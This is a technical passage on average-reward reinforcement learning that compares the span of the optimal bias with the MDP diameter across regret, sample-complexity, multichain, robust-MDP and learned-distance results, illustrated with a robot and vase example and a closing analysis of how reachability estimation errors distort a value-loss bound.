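Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on $\gamma$. In a weakly communicating MDP, the span of the discounted optimal values is at most twice the span of the optimal bias:

$$\text{span}(V^*_R) \le 2\,\text{span}(h^*)$$

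For the proof, let the agent follow a policy that is optimal for the average reward. By the limiting equation from the 1960s, its reward at each step is $\lambda^* + h^*(s_t)$ minus the expected bias of the next state. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and adding up gives its discounted value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right] = \frac{\lambda^*}{1-\gamma} + h^*(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[h^*(s_t)]$$

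The last term is a weighted average of biases, because the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ sum to 1. It therefore differs from $h^*(s_0)$ by at most $\text{span}(h^*)$, so $V^*_R(s_0)$ is at least $\lambda^*/(1-\gamma) - \text{span}(h^*)$. For the policy that is optimal under discounting, the same calculation holds with "at most" in place of "equals", so $V^*_R(s_0)$ is at most $\lambda^*/(1-\gamma) + \text{span}(h^*)$. Every state's optimal value is thus within $\text{span}(h^*)$ of $\lambda^*/(1-\gamma)$, and the optimal values of any two states differ by at most $2\,\text{span}(h^*)$.

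The bound needs the factor of 2 to hold for every discount rate. For the robot that has to alternate between a room with reward 1 and a room with reward 0, the biases differ by 1/2, but the discounted values differ by $1/(1+\gamma)$, which approaches 1 as $\gamma$ approaches 0.

In the vase example, if the glue works on one attempt in twenty and there is a reward only in J, the span of the bias is 21, so the lemma gives a limit of 42.

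| $\gamma$ | Ceiling | Actual span of the optimal values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 17.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20.6 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the lemma is useless, because the ceiling is lower than the lemma's bound. With $\gamma = 0.999$, replacing a span of 1,000 by 42 reduces the number of samples required by Hoeffding's inequality by a factor of about 570.

Travel times alone can give an equally good bound. If the diameter is $D$, then every discounted reachability is at least $\gamma^D$, so the discounted bound limits the span to $(1-\gamma^D)/(1-\gamma)$, which is at most $D$. The lemma's bound is smaller than $D$ only if the span of the bias is less than half the diameter.

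Wei and colleagues use the lemma to analyse an agent that wants a high average reward but learns as if rewards were discounted. Their algorithm is model-free, so it stores value estimates instead of estimated transition probabilities. Over $n$ steps, discounting adds up to about $nH/m$ to the regret, where $H$ is the span of the bias and $m = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. Learning adds about $H\sqrt{mSAn}$, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. A longer horizon reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when the horizon is proportional to $n^{1/3}$, which gives a regret proportional to $n^{2/3}$.

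If the agent could rely only on the ceiling, $m$ would replace $H$ in the learning cost. The best horizon would then grow as $n^{1/5}$ and the regret as $n^{4/5}$. Over a million steps, $n^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $n^{4/5}$ is about 63,000. Model-based algorithms such as UCRL2 achieve lower regret than either, proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

The algorithm needs to know the span in advance, or an upper bound on it such as the diameter. Park, Kwon and Lee (2024), in *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation*, also replace an average-reward problem with a discounted one and rely on a bounded span. They describe the transition probabilities with $d$ parameters, so the number of states can be very large, and obtain a regret of about $dD\sqrt{n}$. Their lower bound is proportional to $d\sqrt{Dn}$.

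### How many samples a known reward function saves

Zurek and Chen (2023), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs*, consider an agent with a simulator, which can sample the next state for any state and action without travelling there first. They prove that about

$$\frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough to find a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better.

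Their method also solves a discounted problem, with $\gamma = 1-\varepsilon/H$, to within an error of $H$. Over an effective horizon of $H/\varepsilon$ steps, this is an error of about $\varepsilon$ per step. But algorithms for general discounted problems need about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, which becomes $SAH/\varepsilon^3$ for this $\gamma$ and an error of $H$. Zurek and Chen remove the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ by proving that $SAH/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples are enough for a weakly communicating MDP whose effective horizon is at least $H$.

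Fewer samples are needed because the variance is smaller. Over a horizon of $m$ steps, an agent's total reward can in general vary by about $m$, so its variance can be about $m^2$. We can divide the horizon into $m/H$ blocks of $H$ steps each. If no state's value exceeds another's by much more than $H$, luck within a block can change the total by only a few times $H$. Each block then adds about $H^2$ to the variance, and the blocks together add about $mH$. With $H = 21$ and $m = 1{,}000$, this is 21,000 instead of a million, and the number of samples falls by the same factor, about 48.

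For a known reward function, the diameter can therefore greatly overstate how many simulator samples an agent needs. Unlike the diameter, the span is finite in every finite weakly communicating MDP, including those with states that the agent can't revisit.

### An exponential diameter with a small span

Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, construct an extreme example. Only state $s_1$ has a reward, of 1. Every action in $s_1$ keeps the agent there, except for a tiny probability $p$ of falling into $s_2$. To get back, the agent has to enter a code. In each of the states $s_2, \dots, s_S$, one action leads to the next state, and from $s_S$ the right action leads to $s_1$. Any wrong action leads to $s_2$, where the code starts again. They choose

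$$p = \frac{16\,\varepsilon}{A^{S-1}}$$

With 10 states, 4 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, falling into $s_2$ takes about 164,000 steps on average, so the diameter is at least that large. But an agent that knows the code can return from $s_2$ in 9 steps, and the span is at most 9. In general, the diameter grows exponentially with the number of states, while the span is at most the number of states.

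As in Bartlett and Tewari's two-state example, the long trip leads away from the best state. For the trip back to $s_1$, their theorem limits the difference in bias to $9\lambda^*$, which is exactly the span. So travel time is still a good guide to value in this example if we measure it towards the best state. The diameter matters if the reward function is unknown. If only $s_2$ had a reward, the agent could stay there by entering wrong actions, and the bias of $s_1$ would be about 164,000 lower.

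The code is still hard to learn despite the small span. An agent without a simulator that starts in $s_1$ has to wait about 164,000 steps on average before it can try the first action of the code. If it follows a policy with the wrong code, it will eventually fall into $s_2$ and stay away from the reward. Tuynman and colleagues prove that every algorithm that reliably finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy needs on the order of $A^{S-1}/\varepsilon$ steps in some MDP of this kind. Knowing the reward function removes the diameter from the limit on value differences, but an agent that has to travel to collect its data may still face a delay as long as the diameter.

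The span is also hard to measure. Tuynman and colleagues describe an MDP with three states in which the agent can either easily get an average reward of 1/2 or travel for about $1/p$ steps to a state that gives an average reward of $r$. If $r$ is just below 1/2, the trip isn't worthwhile and the span is 1/2. If $r$ is just above 1/2, the trip is optimal and the span is $r(1+p)/p$. With $p = 0.01$, changing $r$ from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the span from 0.5 to 51.5, although travel times stay the same. The rewards are random, so the closer $r$ is to 1/2, the more samples an agent needs to tell which case it is in, and no function of $S$, $A$ and $H$ bounds that number.

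Travel times don't have this problem. Tuynman and colleagues therefore estimate the diameter to within a factor of 4 and use the estimate as an upper limit on the span. With a simulator, this takes about $SAD/\varepsilon^2 + S^2AD^2$ samples in total and requires no prior knowledge. Their result doesn't rule out an algorithm that benefits from a small span without estimating it. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) reports that a 2025 algorithm by Zurek and Chen achieves $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ without knowing $H$.

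Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, studies regret in a fixed MDP as the number of steps $n$ goes to infinity. The diameter has to be finite, but its size doesn't appear in the result. The expected regret of his algorithm grows as $K\log n$, where $K$ is the smallest constant that any algorithm with reliably low regret can achieve. This constant measures the least reward the agent can lose through exploration while ruling out every MDP that it could confuse with the true one and in which none of the true MDP's optimal policies is optimal. An exploration plan must enter each state as often as it leaves it, so it includes the trips to unfamiliar states, and $K$ counts the reward lost on these trips rather than the number of steps they take.

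### Irreversible choices and uncertain dynamics

All these results require the best average reward to be the same from every starting state. The vase example without glue violates this requirement. It is a multichain MDP, the general case in which an agent may enter one of several regions that it can't leave. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) separates the agent's problem into navigating to the best region and performing well within it.

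They measure the difficulty of navigation by the gain-dropping time. An action drops the gain if it lowers the expected value of the best average reward the agent can still achieve. The gain-dropping time is the largest expected number of such actions that any policy takes from any starting state. With a reward in J only, breaking the vase drops the gain, and the robot can do it only once, so the gain-dropping time is 1. If the robot could also juggle the vase, with a 1% risk of breaking it at each step, the gain-dropping time would be 100. With glue it is 0, because the best average reward is the same from every state.

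By the travel argument, if an agent can return to its previous state with probability 1, then the gain (the best average reward) can't have fallen, however long the return takes. An action that drops the gain must therefore risk leading to a state from which return isn't certain. The converse is false, since breaking the vase is irreversible under every reward function but doesn't drop the gain if B has the highest reward.

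Zurek and Chen prove that a policy's average reward falls short of the best by at most the sum of two terms. The first is the gain-dropping time multiplied by the largest expected drop that the policy causes in one step, and the second is the error in solving the Bellman equation. For a policy that always juggles, the first term is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, which equals the whole loss from a broken vase.

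So far, the transition probabilities have been fixed, even if the agent didn't know them. Yang and colleagues let an adversary change them after the agent has chosen its policy. For each state and action, the adversary can move a probability of up to $\sigma$ from some next states to others. The robust average reward of a policy is its average reward under the worst such change.

Moving a probability of $\sigma$ from the best state to the worst lowers the expected bias by $\sigma H$. This can happen at every step, so the best robust average is at most $\sigma H$ below the ordinary one. With glue, $H = 21$, and $\sigma = 0.01$ gives a limit of 0.21. To see how close this is, suppose that the adversary breaks the vase in 1% of the steps that the robot spends in I or J and lowers the glue's success rate from 5% to 4%. Getting back from B to J then takes 26.3 steps on average instead of 21. The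 robot spends 100 steps in J between breakages, so its average reward is $100/126.3 \approx 0.79$, a loss of 0.208. (Yang and colleagues assume that under every policy the agent ends up in a single group of states. The example violates this assumption, but the argument for the limit doesn't need it.)

For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ well above $\sigma H$, learning a robust policy takes no more samples than learning an ordinary one, up to constants and logarithms. For smaller tolerances, they prove that the number of samples is about

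$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\min\{H, H_\sigma\} + \sigma H_\sigma^2\Big)$$

where $H_\sigma$ is the span of the bias in the robust problem. In the example $H_\sigma \approx 20.8$, so the second term is about 4.3 and adds a fifth to the total. The two spans happen to be close here, but Yang and colleagues show that either can be arbitrarily larger than the other. Travel times are just as sensitive. If $\sigma$ were 0.05, the adversary could make the glue useless, and the robot could never return from B.

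### Learning distances from experience

To apply the reachability bound to a large environment, an agent has to estimate $\rho(x;y)$, because even a million states form about a trillion ordered pairs. A neural network can estimate reachability for all pairs if it learns a function of two states that generalizes to pairs it hasn't seen.

By the product inequality, the distance $d(x,y) = -\log\rho(x;y)$ obeys the triangle inequality. It is 0 from a state to itself and never negative, but it isn't symmetric. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance from I to B is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$, while the distance from B to I is infinite. A function with these properties is called a quasimetric, which suggests learning a function of this kind. Dividing the distance by $-\log\gamma$ converts it into steps. The sticking door that opens on one attempt in ten has a distance of 7.1 steps, so it is equivalent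 to a trip that always takes 7.1 steps, although its mean travel time is 10.

Wang and colleagues, in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, use a network whose architecture guarantees that its distances satisfy the triangle inequality. They train it to make the distances between randomly chosen states as large as possible while keeping the distance for every observed transition to at most one step. By the triangle inequality, the distance from one state to another can't exceed the number of steps on any observed path between them, so the largest distances allowed are the lengths of the shortest paths. For the vase, the network should learn a distance of one step from I to B, two from J to B, and a distance from B to I that keeps growing.

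This works if nothing is random. If the robot has got through the sticking door once, that transition limits the distance from I to J to one step, however many attempts failed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimated reachability is then 0.9 instead of 0.47, and the value bound is 1 instead of 5.3.

Myers and colleagues, in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that also covers random environments. They compare the expected discounted visits to a goal $g$ from two starting points, the goal itself and the state $s$. Before an agent from $s$ first arrives in $g$, it makes no visits to $g$, and afterwards it behaves as if it had started there. For a stationary policy $\pi$, this gives

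$$f^{\pi,s}(g) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^{\tau_{s\to g}}]\; f^{\pi,g}(g)$$

The logarithm of the ratio $f^{\pi,g}(g)/f^{\pi,s}(g)$ is therefore $-\log \mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^{\tau_{s\to g}}]$, and its minimum over policies is $-\log\rho(s;g)$. If the robot moves from I to J and stays there, it makes 9 discounted visits to J when it starts at I and 10 when it starts at J, so the distance from I to J is $\log(10/9) \approx 0.105$.

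Their method learns the ratio by contrastive learning. Given two states, a network learns to tell whether the second comes from the future of the first or from a random point in the data. The best possible score is the logarithm of how much more often the second state occurs in that future than in the data overall. Subtracting the score for $(s,g)$ from the score for $(g,g)$ cancels the overall frequency of $g$ and leaves the distance. The scores depend on successor features, which are learned summaries of the states an agent will visit later.

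If all the data come from one policy, this distance can be too long but not too short, because reachability is a maximum over policies. With a mixture of policies, it can also be too short. Suppose the data from $s$ come mostly from a policy that goes to $g$ and stays there, while the data from $g$ come mostly from one that leaves at once. The estimate of visits to $g$ from $g$ is then too low, which makes $g$ seem closer to $s$ than it is.

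Wang and colleagues tested their method on standard goal-reaching tasks, with states or images as input, and on a discretized version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They report that it performed better than earlier methods and needed less data. Myers and colleagues report that their agents could combine parts of different recorded trajectories into new routes, and sometimes learned faster than earlier methods, including those based on quasimetrics.

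Success at reaching goals is only indirect evidence that the learned distances are accurate. An agent that moves to whichever neighbouring state is closest to the goal needs only to rank those states correctly, and halving every distance leaves the ranking unchanged. Halving them would change the value bound, though, because the bound depends on the size of the distances.

### How estimation errors affect the bound

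Suppose that an agent overestimates the reachability of $s'$ from $s$ by $\delta$. It then computes a bound of

$$\frac{1-\rho(s;s')-\delta}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1-\rho(s;s')}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

which is too low by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is too low by 5. If the true reachability is 0.94, for instance, the correct bound is 6, but the agent computes 1 and treats the loss as no worse than a one-step delay. If it could have stayed in $s'$, some reward function really does cause a loss of 6. An underestimate of reachability makes the bound too high, which is safe but may make the agent too cautious.

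The same error of 0.05 costs 0.5 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 with $\gamma = 0.999$. To keep the error in the bound below 1, the agent must know reachability to within $1-\gamma$. Estimating distances in steps avoids this growing demand for precision. If the true distance is $k$ steps and the estimate is $j$ steps too short, the bound is too low by

$$\gamma^{k-j}\;\frac{1-\gamma^j}{1-\gamma} \le j$$

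With $\gamma = 0.99$, underestimating the travel distance by five steps lowers the bound by 4.9 when the true distance is six steps and by 1.9 when it is a hundred.

The exception is an impossible trip, such as from a state where a vase is broken to one where it is intact. A network that always gives finite distances might make this trip 100 steps long. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound would then be 63 instead of 100. The error spreads because of the triangle inequality. If the network gives a finite distance from the broken vase to the intact one, it must also give a finite distance from the broken vase to every state that the robot can reach from the intact one.

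Errors also become more harmful when an agent chooses actions by their estimated reachability, because it tends to pick the most overestimated ones. Suppose 20 actions have the same true reachability, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.037 on average, which makes the bound too low by 3.7 when $\gamma = 0.99$. This could affect a safety layer like the one in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, which lets an agent continue while its estimated chance of returning stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and the same $\gamma$, the loss is at most 10 if the estimate is correct, but it may be as much as 15 if the estimate is 0.05 too high.

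A direct test gives a more reliable estimate. The agent tries to return many times with one fixed policy and averages $\gamma^\tau$ over the attempts, counting failures as 0. No policy's expected discount exceeds $\rho(s;s')$, so an imperfect policy makes the bound too high, and only sampling error can make it too low. By Hoeffding's inequality, 600 independent attempts keep the overestimate of the expected discount below 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 15,000 keep it below 0.01. Each attempt must start in the state the agent would need to return from, so testing whether a broken vase can be repaired requires a simulator or many broken vases.
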